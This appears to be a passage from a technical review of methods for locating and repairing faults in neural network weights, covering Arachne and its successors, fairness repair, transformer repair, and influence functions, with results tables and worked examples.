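| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient alone | 13.6% | 11.7% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random choice | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Clothing | Arachne | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Clothing | Gradient alone | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
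| Clothing | Random choice | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient alone | 10.7% | 6.8% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random choice | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

The 2022 version gives Arachne's break rate on CIFAR-10 as 0.31% in the text but as 0.031, or 3.1%, in the results table. The reported net change in correct predictions agrees with the table. The network misclassified about 2,750 of 10,000 images, so repairing 7.4% of those errors corrects about 204. Breaking 3.1% of the 7,250 correct predictions loses about 225, which gives a small net loss like the one reported. At a break rate of 0.31%, the network would have gained about 180 correct predictions.

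On CIFAR-10 and clothing, choosing weights by gradient alone repaired more errors than Arachne, which also uses forward impact. Using forward impact did reduce the damage, substantially on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on clothing. Sohn and colleagues suggest that weights chosen by gradient alone may contribute little to the output, so the search has to change them drastically to correct an image, which disturbs other images too. They did not measure how much the weights changed in this experiment.

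Choosing weights at random left the CIFAR-10 and clothing networks more accurate overall than Arachne did, because it changed so few predictions. Arachne is meant for cases where the targeted errors matter more than the new ones, and the paper recommends retraining to improve general accuracy.

### Repairing one type of error

Arachne repairs a larger share of errors when they are all of one type. Sohn and colleagues divided each test set in half, used one half to repair a single type of error and tested the repair on the other. On CIFAR-10, the repair corrected 83% of the cats misclassified as dogs in the first half and 71% in the second. For shirts misclassified as T-shirts, the figures were 75% and 59%. Results on the traffic signs were erratic because there were too few examples of each error, and one repair made the targeted error more frequent.

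These repairs largely exchange one error for its opposite. On unseen CIFAR-10 images, repairing errors on cats raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by 37. On clothing images, accuracy on shirts rose by 19 points and accuracy on T-shirts fell by 24. Both effects almost disappeared when positive and negative inputs were weighted equally instead of by a factor of ten. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues described a repair as shifting the network's internal priorities rather than teaching it anything new. The results fit that description, since a network that had learned to distinguish cats from dogs better would not have to lose accuracy on dogs to gain it on cats.

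*An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, by Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, supports this with results for individual images. The study applied Arachne to nine combinations of network and error type. Arachne tended to repair errors the network had made with low confidence and to leave confident errors unrepaired. The correct predictions it broke were also mostly low-confidence. A simple statistical model using only the original network's output probabilities and losses could predict which correct predictions Arachne would break (average AUC 0.931) and which errors it would repair (average AUC 0.768).

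Many different changes to the weights would switch the category of images near the boundary between two categories. The study did not repeat the search on randomly chosen weights, so it cannot show how many of the same images would have changed category then too.

To examine the role of the search, Sohn and colleagues trained only the weights that Arachne had located, using ordinary gradient descent instead of differential evolution. The predictions barely changed, whereas Arachne repaired an average of 61.3% of the unseen targeted errors on the same fifteen combinations of network and error type. The researchers suggest that gradient descent gets stuck where the loss changes irregularly with the weights. Locating the weights was evidently not enough to repair the errors, but the experiment does not show whether differential evolution would have succeeded with other weights.

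They also compared Arachne with Apricot, a 2019 method that trains extra copies of a network on parts of the training data and moves the weights towards the copies that classify an input correctly. Apricot repaired 10.2% of the targeted errors and took 1.6 to 9.6 hours, while Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes. However, Apricot aims to improve general accuracy, and they had adapted it to target single error types and shortened its training. On one CIFAR-10 network, Apricot raised test accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to 74.4%.

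Repeated repairs can noticeably reduce a network's accuracy. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues tried to correct 20 misclassified CIFAR-10 images one after another, starting each attempt from the network produced by the last successful repair. They corrected 15, but accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, which is about 115 fewer images classified correctly.

### Separating error types, and tuning without the training data

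The 2019 experiments also suggest that different errors lead Arachne to different weights. For the most frequent clothing error, it located about five weights per run but only 52 different ones over 30 runs, compared with about 149 if the runs had not overlapped. When each run used errors of several types, the number of different weights rose to 101, although Arachne located slightly fewer per run. Mixed errors were also harder to repair. On CIFAR-10, Arachne corrected 18% of the errors it was given when they were mixed, and 34% to 49% when they shared a type.

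This is a reason to treat each type of error separately. In *Distributed repair of deep neural networks* (2023), Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues introduced DistrRep, which runs a separate localisation for each error type. The repairs for two types can still conflict. Shirts misread as T-shirts and T-shirts misread as shirts are both among the clothing classifier's four most frequent errors. The weights into "shirt" should rise to correct the first error and fall to correct the second, so separate localisations may select the same weights for opposite changes.

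*Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presents I-REPAIR, a method that does not need access to the training data, so someone who has bought or downloaded a trained network could use it. I-REPAIR compares gradients to select weights, then tunes them to correct a given set of misclassified inputs.

### Learning from the training history

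Arachne chooses its positive inputs at random, and many of them may be in no danger from a repair. In *NeuRecover*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) used the network's training history to find more informative ones. They compared the final network with a copy saved one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier. They call inputs that changed from right to wrong in that last epoch "regressed" and those that changed from wrong to right "improved".

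NeuRecover computes the gradient and the forward impact of each weight on both groups, and records how much the weight changed between the two copies. It selects the weights that rank among the highest on all three of gradient for regressed inputs, forward impact for regressed inputs, and change in value. It then removes any weight that also ranks among the highest on both gradient and forward impact for improved inputs. Suppose weights A, B and C matter for the regressed inputs, but only A and B changed much in the last epoch. If B also matters for the improved inputs, only A remains.

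The method covers all fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but not convolutional ones. It also needs the saved copy, which a user may not have. The only errors it uses as evidence are the regressed images, which made up 7% to 41% of the misclassified test images in the networks that Tokui and colleagues tested.

NeuRecover also changes Arachne's search. The 2019 fitness function counted the images corrected and the images preserved, so the balance between the two goals depended on how many images of each kind the user supplied. Tokui and colleagues replaced the counts with proportions. They also chose the positive inputs with the largest errors, on the theory that protecting the images closest to being misclassified will protect the others.

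They tested the method on nine networks, combining three architectures with CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs. Since the code for Arachne was not public, they wrote their own version of the 2019 method. Averaging their published results over the nine networks, each trained for ten epochs, gives these figures:

| Method | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 11.1% | 3.8% |
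| NeuRecover, ignoring how much weights changed | 13.5% | 4.0% |
| NeuRecover, keeping weights that matter for improved inputs | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| NeuRecover with Arachne's fitness function | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Arachne | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| Retraining with the repair data added | 29.1% | 4.5% |

NeuRecover broke far fewer predictions than Arachne on average, but most of this advantage came from the new fitness function. With Arachne's fitness function, NeuRecover's localisation broke more predictions than Arachne's localisation did. Removing the weights that matter for improved inputs helped a little, as Tokui and colleagues intended, but it also reduced the number of repairs. The experiment did not test randomly chosen weights, so it does not show how much any localisation step contributed beyond the search.

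Individual results also varied somewhat around the averages. There were 18 comparisons, including networks trained for five epochs and for ten. NeuRecover had a higher break rate than Arachne in 6 of them. It raised overall accuracy in 7, and Arachne did so in 1.

Retraining repaired far more errors than NeuRecover while breaking a similar share of correct predictions, so Tokui and colleagues recommend NeuRecover for specific errors, which retraining is less likely to fix. On cats misclassified as dogs and shirts misclassified as T-shirts, NeuRecover broke an average of 0.9% of correct predictions over six networks, compared with 8.9% for Arachne and 5.7% for retraining. But it also repaired only 5.9% of the targeted errors, compared with 36.5% for Arachne and 18.3% for retraining. In two of the three clothing networks, it corrected only about 2% of the misclassified shirts, so it broke few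 correct predictions partly because it changed so little.

Tokui and colleagues argue that this caution is valuable when engineers must examine every new failure for safety reasons. Retraining can replace many of the individual errors in a category while leaving their number almost unchanged, and engineers would then have to check all the new ones.

### Unequal errors between groups

A fault can also be a difference in a network's accuracy between two groups. In the 2022 version, Sohn and colleagues tried Arachne on a network that classified faces as male or female. Women appeared in 22.4% of the images in the dataset, and the network misclassified 13.2% of the women in the test data and 2.7% of the men. After a repair aimed at 18 misclassified women, the error rates were 11.5% for women and 5.6% for men.

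The gap narrowed from 10.5 percentage points to 5.9, but mostly because the network became worse at classifying men. In 1,000 pictures with the same share of women as the collection, the repair would remove about 4 errors on women and add more than 20 on men. It would therefore be of little use to an engineer who wanted fewer women misclassified and not just a smaller gap. Sohn and colleagues accept a loss of accuracy in exchange for a quick correction.

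Arachne's fitness function counts correct predictions and does not measure the gap between groups. In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) account for fairness in both the fault localisation and the search for a repair. They define a fault as biased behaviour towards a group and look for the weights that contribute most to it. The method handles binary classifiers and determines from the data which of two groups is disadvantaged.

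Openja and colleagues used four measures of fairness, including statistical parity difference (the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive the favourable prediction) and disparate impact (the ratio of those shares). They report that, on four face-image datasets and four tabular datasets, FairFLRep consistently improved fairness more than existing methods, including Arachne, while preserving accuracy and taking less time. Removing the fairness measure from either the localisation or the search made the results worse, so the localisation seems to have helped independently of the search.

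This definition of a fault differs from the other methods' definition because a group difference can exist without any wrong predictions. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women in a dataset have the favourable label, a network that classifies everyone correctly has a statistical parity difference of 30 points. Its disparate impact is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.8 in US employment guidelines. To close that gap, the network would have to contradict some of the labels, so a break rate based on those labels would count part of the intended repair as damage.

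### Transformers and the number of weights

RepTran adapts Arachne to transformers. It works on a feed-forward network, the part of each transformer block made up of two fully connected layers. The network that Ishimoto and colleagues repaired in 2026 has 3,072 neurons between the layers and about 4.7 million weights.

RepTran first scores these neurons. It sums the variance of each neuron's activation and the sizes of its covariances with all the other neurons, once on correctly classified images and once on the targeted errors. The difference between the two sums measures how differently the neuron varies in the two groups. RepTran rescales this difference and the neuron's average activation on the errors to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies them to get the neuron's score. It then multiplies each weight's gradient loss and forward impact by the score of the neuron that the weight connects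 to, averages the two results and selects the weights with the highest averages.

The variance part of the score has a statistical weakness because each benchmark had only 14 to 56 targeted errors but thousands of correct images. In a small sample, unrelated neurons appear correlated by chance. Suppose all the neurons vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The absolute values of one neuron's estimated covariances with the other 3,071 would add up to about 580 with 19 images, but only about 26 with 9,000. The neuron would seem to behave very differently on errors even if nothing had changed, and the apparent difference would be larger for neurons whose activations vary more.

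Ishimoto and colleagues tested the two parts of the neuron score by leaving out each in turn, changing 236 weights each time. Leaving out the average activation significantly lowered the repair rate on Tiny-ImageNet, one of the two image datasets. Leaving out the variance made no significant difference on either dataset. Average activation therefore accounts for most of the neuron score's benefit.

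In the results given earlier, RepTran changed 472 weights and Arachne only 11 on average. To separate the effect of the scores from that of the number of weights, Ishimoto and colleagues created ArachneW, which averages gradient loss and forward impact and selects as many top-ranking weights as the user wants. They compared the methods using the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of correct predictions preserved. This mean ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both values are high.

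| Weights changed | CIFAR-100: RepTran | CIFAR-100: ArachneW | CIFAR-100: random | Tiny-ImageNet: RepTran | Tiny-ImageNet: ArachneW | Tiny-ImageNet: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

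RepTran and ArachneW had almost equal repair rates when each selected 472 weights, so most of the gap between RepTran's average repair rate of 74.7% and Arachne's 17.1% comes from the number of weights selected. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher than ArachneW's in only one of the eight comparisons, with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. Both methods did far better than random selection for every number of weights tested. This is the best evidence in this line of work that gradient loss and forward impact identify useful weights. The results also suggest that Arachne's Pareto front was too small for this network.

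RepTran's break rates may be partly due to its fitness function, which averages scores separately over the positive and the negative inputs. If there are 19 targeted errors and about 9,000 correct images, one repaired error counts as much as roughly 470 broken predictions, even before applying the factor that favours repairs. That would explain why changing this factor from 1 to 10 had no significant effect, although it had a large effect in Arachne, which adds up individual scores.

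Ishimoto and colleagues justify repairing only the last of the network's 12 blocks partly by showing that its neurons had the highest neuron scores. RepTran itself produces these scores, so they cannot confirm that it is repairing the right block.

Ishimoto and colleagues also compared RepTran with methods that change all the weights in the same feed-forward network. One variant of PRoViT, a repair method for image transformers, trains the whole feed-forward network until it classifies every image in the repair set correctly. On average, its repair rate was 10% higher than RepTran's in relative terms and its break rate was 20% higher, and it took 84% less time. Another variant trains for one epoch and then corrects the remaining errors with linear programming, an exact optimisation method. Compared with RepTran, it had a 5% higher repair rate and a 20% lower break rate, but took 51% longer.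 Selecting 472 weights out of 4.7 million therefore gave no clear advantage over changing them all.

Ishimoto and colleagues measured the overlap between the weights that RepTran and ArachneW selected, as the number in common divided by the number that either method selected. The median was 0.13, or about 109 shared weights for two lists of 472. Yet the two methods repaired nearly the same images. Of 367 targeted test errors, there were 5 that only RepTran corrected in all five runs and another 5 that only ArachneW did. Largely different sets of weights can evidently correct the same errors, so a successful repair does not identify a unique location for the fault.

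## Influence functions: from training examples to parameters, from 2017

Unlike Arachne and its successors, which examine a finished network, influence functions go back to the training data. They estimate how the fitted weights would differ if the network had trained without a particular example, and how a prediction would change as a result. If some of the clothing classifier's training pictures show shirts wrongly labelled "T-shirt", an influence function should rank those pictures high among the causes of the misread shirts. The same calculation produces a shift for every weight, which could show where in the network the wrong labels had their effect. Researchers have tested the ranking of examples much more than the weight shifts.

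### From an odd measurement to a training example

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. In 1974, Frank Hampel described an influence curve, which gives the effect of slightly increasing the weight of one observation. The effect on an average is proportional to the observation's distance from it, so one extreme measurement can move the average by any amount, while the effect on a median is limited. Around 1980, Cook and Weisberg used similar reasoning to find the observations that most affect a fitted regression. These early studies used very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) cites one study with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

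Koh and Liang adapted the method to machine learning. Their derivation assumes that training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples, so the gradient of the average loss is zero there. Adding a small multiple ε of one training example's loss to this average changes the gradient at those weights from zero to ε × g, where g is the gradient of that example's loss. The old weights therefore no longer minimise the loss, and they must shift by some amount Δ to make the gradient zero again.

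The Hessian, H, which is the matrix of all the second derivatives of the average loss, determines how far they shift. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss changes by about H × Δ. Setting the whole gradient to zero gives H × Δ + ε × g = 0, so Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × g. Removing an example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which gives:

shift in the weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

The estimated effect on the test loss is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's shift multiplied by the gradient of the test loss with respect to that weight. If the sum is positive, removing the training example would increase the test loss, so the example was helpful, and if it is negative, the example was harmful.

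Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and 100 training examples. The Hessian has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves sharply along a and gently along b.

| | Weight a | Weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the average loss | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient on the training example | 1 | 1 |
| Shift if the example is removed | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Gradient on the test input | 2 | 0.5 |
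| Contribution to the change in test loss | 0.002 | 0.050 |

The training example has the same gradient for both weights, but removing it shifts b a hundred times as far as a. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the resistance of the other training examples, which here is much stronger for a than for b. The test loss changes by 0.052, almost all of it through b. Multiplying the training and test gradients without the Hessian would give 2 for a and 0.5 for b, which would rank a above b.

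The Hessian affects the ranking of examples too. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and calculated the influence of each training picture on a picture of a 7. When they left out the Hessian, every training picture of a 7 seemed helpful and every picture of a 1 seemed harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful pictures were 7s.

### Assumptions and damping

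The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives everywhere and curves upwards in every direction, so that it has only one minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions. Neural networks usually don't, because ReLU has a kink at zero, training often stops early, and different weights can give the same predictions. If the loss is flat along some direction, the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula divides by zero.

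The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the example, setting λ to 1 changes the curvatures to 11 and 1.1, and the shifts to about 0.0009 and 0.009, so the shift in b is now only ten times the shift in a. With λ at 100, both shifts are about 0.0001. Strong damping therefore removes the information that distinguishes an influence function from a plain gradient score.

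### Dividing the effect among the weights

An influence function normally gives one number for each training example, which is the sum of the contributions of all the weights. To locate parameters, one has to stop before the sum and examine either how far the weights shift or how much they contribute, by weight or by layer. These two measures can disagree, because a weight can shift a long way without affecting the network's result on the test input.

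The shifts also depend on the scale of the weights. The rescaling described earlier, which halves a ReLU neuron's incoming weights without changing any prediction, also halves the shifts in those weights. The shifts' contributions to the test loss stay the same, because the gradients of the loss with respect to those weights double.

But the contributions depend on the choice of parameters. Describing the two-weight model by u = a + b and v = b, instead of a and b, leaves its predictions unchanged. The total effect is still 0.052, because removing the example leads to the same new model. The shift in u is 0.101 and the shift in v is 0.1. The test gradient is 2 for u and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for v, because increasing v while u stays fixed lowers a by the same amount. The contributions are therefore 0.202 for u and −0.150 for v, compared with 0.002 for a and 0.050 for b.

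The original split can still help to plan a repair, because a repair has to edit the weights that the network stores. But it is weaker evidence that b is responsible for the effect, since an equally valid description divides the effect differently. Low-rank adaptation always has this ambiguity, because many pairs of its small matrices multiply to give the same change in a layer. Totals for whole layers are safer, because recombining the weights within a layer leaves its total unchanged. Damping weakens this guarantee, because it adds the same λ to every curvature, while curvatures depend on the scale of the weights.

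### Approximating the Hessian

For the clothing classifier, inverting the Hessian directly would take on the order of 500 trillion operations. Koh and Liang avoided this by computing only the product of the inverse and one gradient. One of their two methods was LiSSA, which starts with the gradient v and repeats the step:

new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. For a single weight with v = 1 and curvature 0.1, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching the correct value of 10. With curvature 10 they are 1, −8, 73, and keep growing in size. Users therefore scale the loss down, but dividing it by 10 also reduces the smaller curvature to 0.01, and after 100 terms the estimate for that weight is only 63% of its final value. Stopping early underestimates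 the shifts in weights with low curvature, much as damping does.

Many methods replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives and never has negative curvature. Each entry is the product of two weights' gradients, averaged over the data, so a diagonal entry is one weight's average squared gradient. Strictly, the labels used to compute these gradients should be sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, but many methods use the true labels.

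K-FAC makes this matrix manageable by handling layers separately and splitting each layer's part of the matrix into two factors. In a fully connected layer, a weight's gradient is the incoming activation multiplied by the gradient at the receiving neuron. K-FAC averages the products of activations in one small matrix and the products of neuron gradients in another, then multiplies the two averages. For the clothing classifier's first layer, the full matrix would have about 6.1 billion entries, while the two factors have 614,656 (784 × 784) and 10,000 (100 × 100).

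This saving can introduce error, because a product of averages can differ from the average of the products. Suppose a pixel is 2 on one picture and 0 on another, while the receiving neuron's gradient is 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The weight's gradient is zero on both pictures, so its Fisher value should be zero. But the squared pixel value and the squared neuron gradient each average 2, so K-FAC multiplies these averages and gives 4.

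EK-FAC reduces this error. It finds the principal directions (eigenvectors) of each factor and combines them into as many directions as the layer has weights. It then goes through the data again to measure the average squared gradient along each combined direction. To apply the inverse, it divides a gradient's component along each direction by this measured value plus damping. In the example, the second measurement would restore the correct value of zero. EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, and its directions come from the K-FAC factors. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that more data cannot remove these errors.

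Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to calculate influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image transformers with 300 million. They found the estimates competitive with those of iterative methods that require much more computation.

Because EK-FAC handles each layer separately, the total influence is a sum of layer contributions. Grosse and colleagues found that, on average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers. Examples influential through the lowest and highest layers tended to share wording with the query, while those influential through the middle layers were related to it in more abstract ways. The even spread gives little support for confining a repair to one layer, but it is an average over many queries, so the influence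 on a particular error may be concentrated in fewer layers.

### Finding and removing harmful training data

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a planted fault in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The training data had 20,000 patients, including 24 children, of whom 3 had been readmitted. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left 4 children, 3 of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

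They first looked for the fault in the model's parameters. The obvious candidate was the coefficient of the feature that marks a patient as a child, but 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients. They then picked a misclassified child and calculated the influence of every training example on that prediction. The four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A further calculation, which estimates the effect of slightly altering a training example, showed that the child feature was an important part of their influence. The model was a logistic regression, so each coefficient belonged to a named feature, whereas the weights of a neural network have no such labels.

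In a second test, they reversed the labels on 10% of a spam filter's 4,147 training emails. They ranked the emails by how much each one influenced its own loss, then simulated a person checking the list from the top. Accuracy recovered after fewer checks than with a ranking by training loss or a random order.

Xie, Guo and colleagues introduced RNNRepair in 2021 for the same purpose in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. It groups the network's internal states into a simplified model, then uses this model to link a wrong prediction to training sequences or parts of them. It doesn't use the Hessian, so its "influence" measures similarity in internal behaviour rather than estimating the effect of retraining.

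Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, combined the search for harmful training examples with a repair. Removing each example in turn and checking the failures would take far too long, so they reversed the calculation. They train the network briefly on the correct answers to the failures, then measure how much the log-probability of each training example's label falls. A fall from −0.2 to −0.5 gives a score of 0.3, which means that the example conflicts with correcting the failures. One round of training is enough to score the whole training set.

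To repair the network, they restore its original weights and train it to assign a lower probability to the labels of the conflicting examples. Both steps penalize moving each weight in proportion to its Fisher value. If the Fisher values of a and b in the earlier example were 10 and 0.1, the penalty would be a hundred times larger for moving a than for moving b the same distance. The penalty therefore directs the change to weights that matter little to the rest of the data, although the method never lists faulty weights. Replacing the training on the failures with a single step, scaled by the inverse Fisher matrix, reproduces the influence function of Koh and Liang.

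Tanno and colleagues report that their approach outperformed the baselines at both finding harmful examples and correcting failures when the training data contained incorrect labels or degraded inputs. They acknowledge that failures can have other causes, such as the model's design or the way it was trained. If the clothing classifier confuses shirts with T-shirts because collars are hard to see at 28 by 28 pixels, there may be no harmful pictures to remove.

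Tanno and colleagues decided against retraining from scratch without the harmful examples, partly because the new network might differ from the original in unrelated ways and lose some of its good behaviour. A repair has to preserve that behaviour, so exact retraining is not always the right standard for judging an influence estimate.

### Restricting the change to selected weights

An influence function normally shifts every weight, including many that have little to do with the example. In *Deeper Understanding of Black-box Predictions via Generalized Influence Functions* (2023), Lyu, Jang and colleagues suspected that errors in these small shifts add up, which would explain why the estimates get worse in larger networks. Their generalised influence function shifts only selected weights.

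Interactions between weights make this harder than it sounds. Suppose the Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the training example has gradient (1, 0), and there are 100 examples. The ordinary formula shifts the first weight by 0.01 and the second by −0.01. If only the first weight may change, there are at least three possible answers:

| Method | Shift in the first weight |
|---|---|
| Calculate both shifts and keep the first | 0.010 |
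| Treat the second weight as a constant | 0.005 |
| Generalised influence function | 0.004 |

The first answer is wrong because a shift of 0.01 is right only if the second weight moves too. Lyu and colleagues also reject the second answer, on the grounds that it neglects the effect of the fixed weight. Their formula chooses the shift that brings the gradient for all the weights, fixed ones included, as close to zero as possible:

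shift ≈ (1/n) × (AᵀA)⁻¹ × Aᵀ × g

A contains the Hessian columns for the selected weights, and Aᵀ is its transpose. In this example, however, holding the second weight constant gives the lowest loss on the remaining data. The generalised formula serves partly to reduce a gradient that cannot change the fixed weight. Its clearer advantage is computational, because a modified version of LiSSA always converges once the loss is scaled down far enough, even if the original Hessian has negative curvature.

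Lyu and colleagues select weights by the size of the outputs or gradients they produce on the data in question, rather than by the influence function. They select the same percentage in each layer and compare these selections with the lowest-ranked weights and with random ones. They report that updating 5% of the weights removed a category, or changed its labels, more accurately than other influence functions did, while preserving test accuracy. The experiments used small networks and compared the results with networks retrained on the changed data. They are evidence that restricting an update can help undo part of the training, but they do not test whether the selected weights cause a network's natural errors.

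Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup introduced in 2023 to remove the effect of particular training data, also uses Fisher values to choose which weights to change. For each weight, it divides the average squared gradient on the data to be forgotten by the average squared gradient on all the training data, and shrinks the weight if the ratio exceeds a threshold. For example, if the two averages are 0.05 and 0.002 and the threshold is 10, the ratio is 25, so the method shrinks the weight. At a typical setting, it would multiply the weight by 0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 0.04.

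This ratio resembles Arachne's combined score, but without the added 1 in the denominator, so small values on the wider data can make it very large. To repair a classifier, one could use the negative inputs as the data to be forgotten. But the ratio, like parameter-space saliency, ignores the gradient's sign. The method always shrinks the weights it selects, which makes sense for erasing information but could worsen an error caused by a weight that is too small.

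### Comparison with retraining

The most direct test of an influence estimate is to remove the training example, retrain and measure the change in test loss. Koh and Liang did this for the 500 most influential training images in a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights before it had fully converged. For its 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

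In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks and found much weaker agreement. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, the approximations used for large networks cannot explain these low correlations.

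Basu and colleagues compared influence estimates for image networks with the results of retraining, using the 40 most influential training images. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | Digits, test image with highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
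| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were mostly better for the test image with the highest loss, which is encouraging for fault localisation because misclassified images tend to have high losses. But each figure comes from a single test image, and results vary widely between images. For one small network, the rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. Weight decay did not always improve the estimates. For ResNet18 on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

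On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, starting with models that satisfy the convexity assumption. They concluded that the procedures for validating the estimates may cause some of the apparent fragility.

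Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already offered a more specific explanation. They divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones.
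- If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The calculation of the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

Different starting points, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the disagreement in every task Bae and colleagues tried. The errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They therefore argue that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the network would change if it were made to forget one example while its weights and its predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values.

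They tested this on handwritten digits by deleting randomly chosen training examples. The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss under each standard.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
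| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments deleted only 20 examples for each network, so most of the correlations with retraining are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Random deletion is also a harder test than the one Basu and colleagues used, because most single examples have very little effect. When Basu and colleagues tested less influential training images, the agreement fell sharply. The correlations in the last column are high despite this difficulty, but the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

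The appropriate standard depends on the purpose. Retraining the network without certain training pictures shows more directly whether they caused an error. For a repair, the question that Bae and colleagues describe may be more useful, since it concerns how to change the existing network while leaving its other predictions alone.

### Influence in language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that influence functions mostly fail on such models. They used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which each have about 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the training data mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. When the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, the training example ranked most influential should have been one of the 20.

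The influence methods ranked a harmful example first in 82.5% to 95.0% of cases when there were equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. When 8% of the examples were harmful, they did so in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases for Llama2 and 10.0% to 21.2% for Mistral, while choosing at random would have succeeded about 8% of the time. Looking for the training example with the most similar internal representation succeeded in 97.7% and 96.0% of cases.

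Li and colleagues mostly judge a method by whether it returns examples of the expected category. This favours measures of similarity, even though an example can belong to the same category as a query and have little effect on the answer. In this experiment, the harmful examples clearly did have an effect as a group. Harmful prompts succeeded against Llama2 in 0.48% of cases after training on harmless data alone and in 90.48% after training on the mixture, so an influence method that almost never ranks one of those examples first is missing something important.

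One explanation they offer is that damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the result is close to a plain gradient comparison. This would explain why methods with and without the Hessian often gave similar results. But the proof relies on the Hessian having curvature in only a few directions, which is not sufficient. With damping of 0.1, the damped inverse is about 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10 and 10 in a flat direction. The approximation works only if damping is large compared with the curvature in the directions that matter for the gradients.

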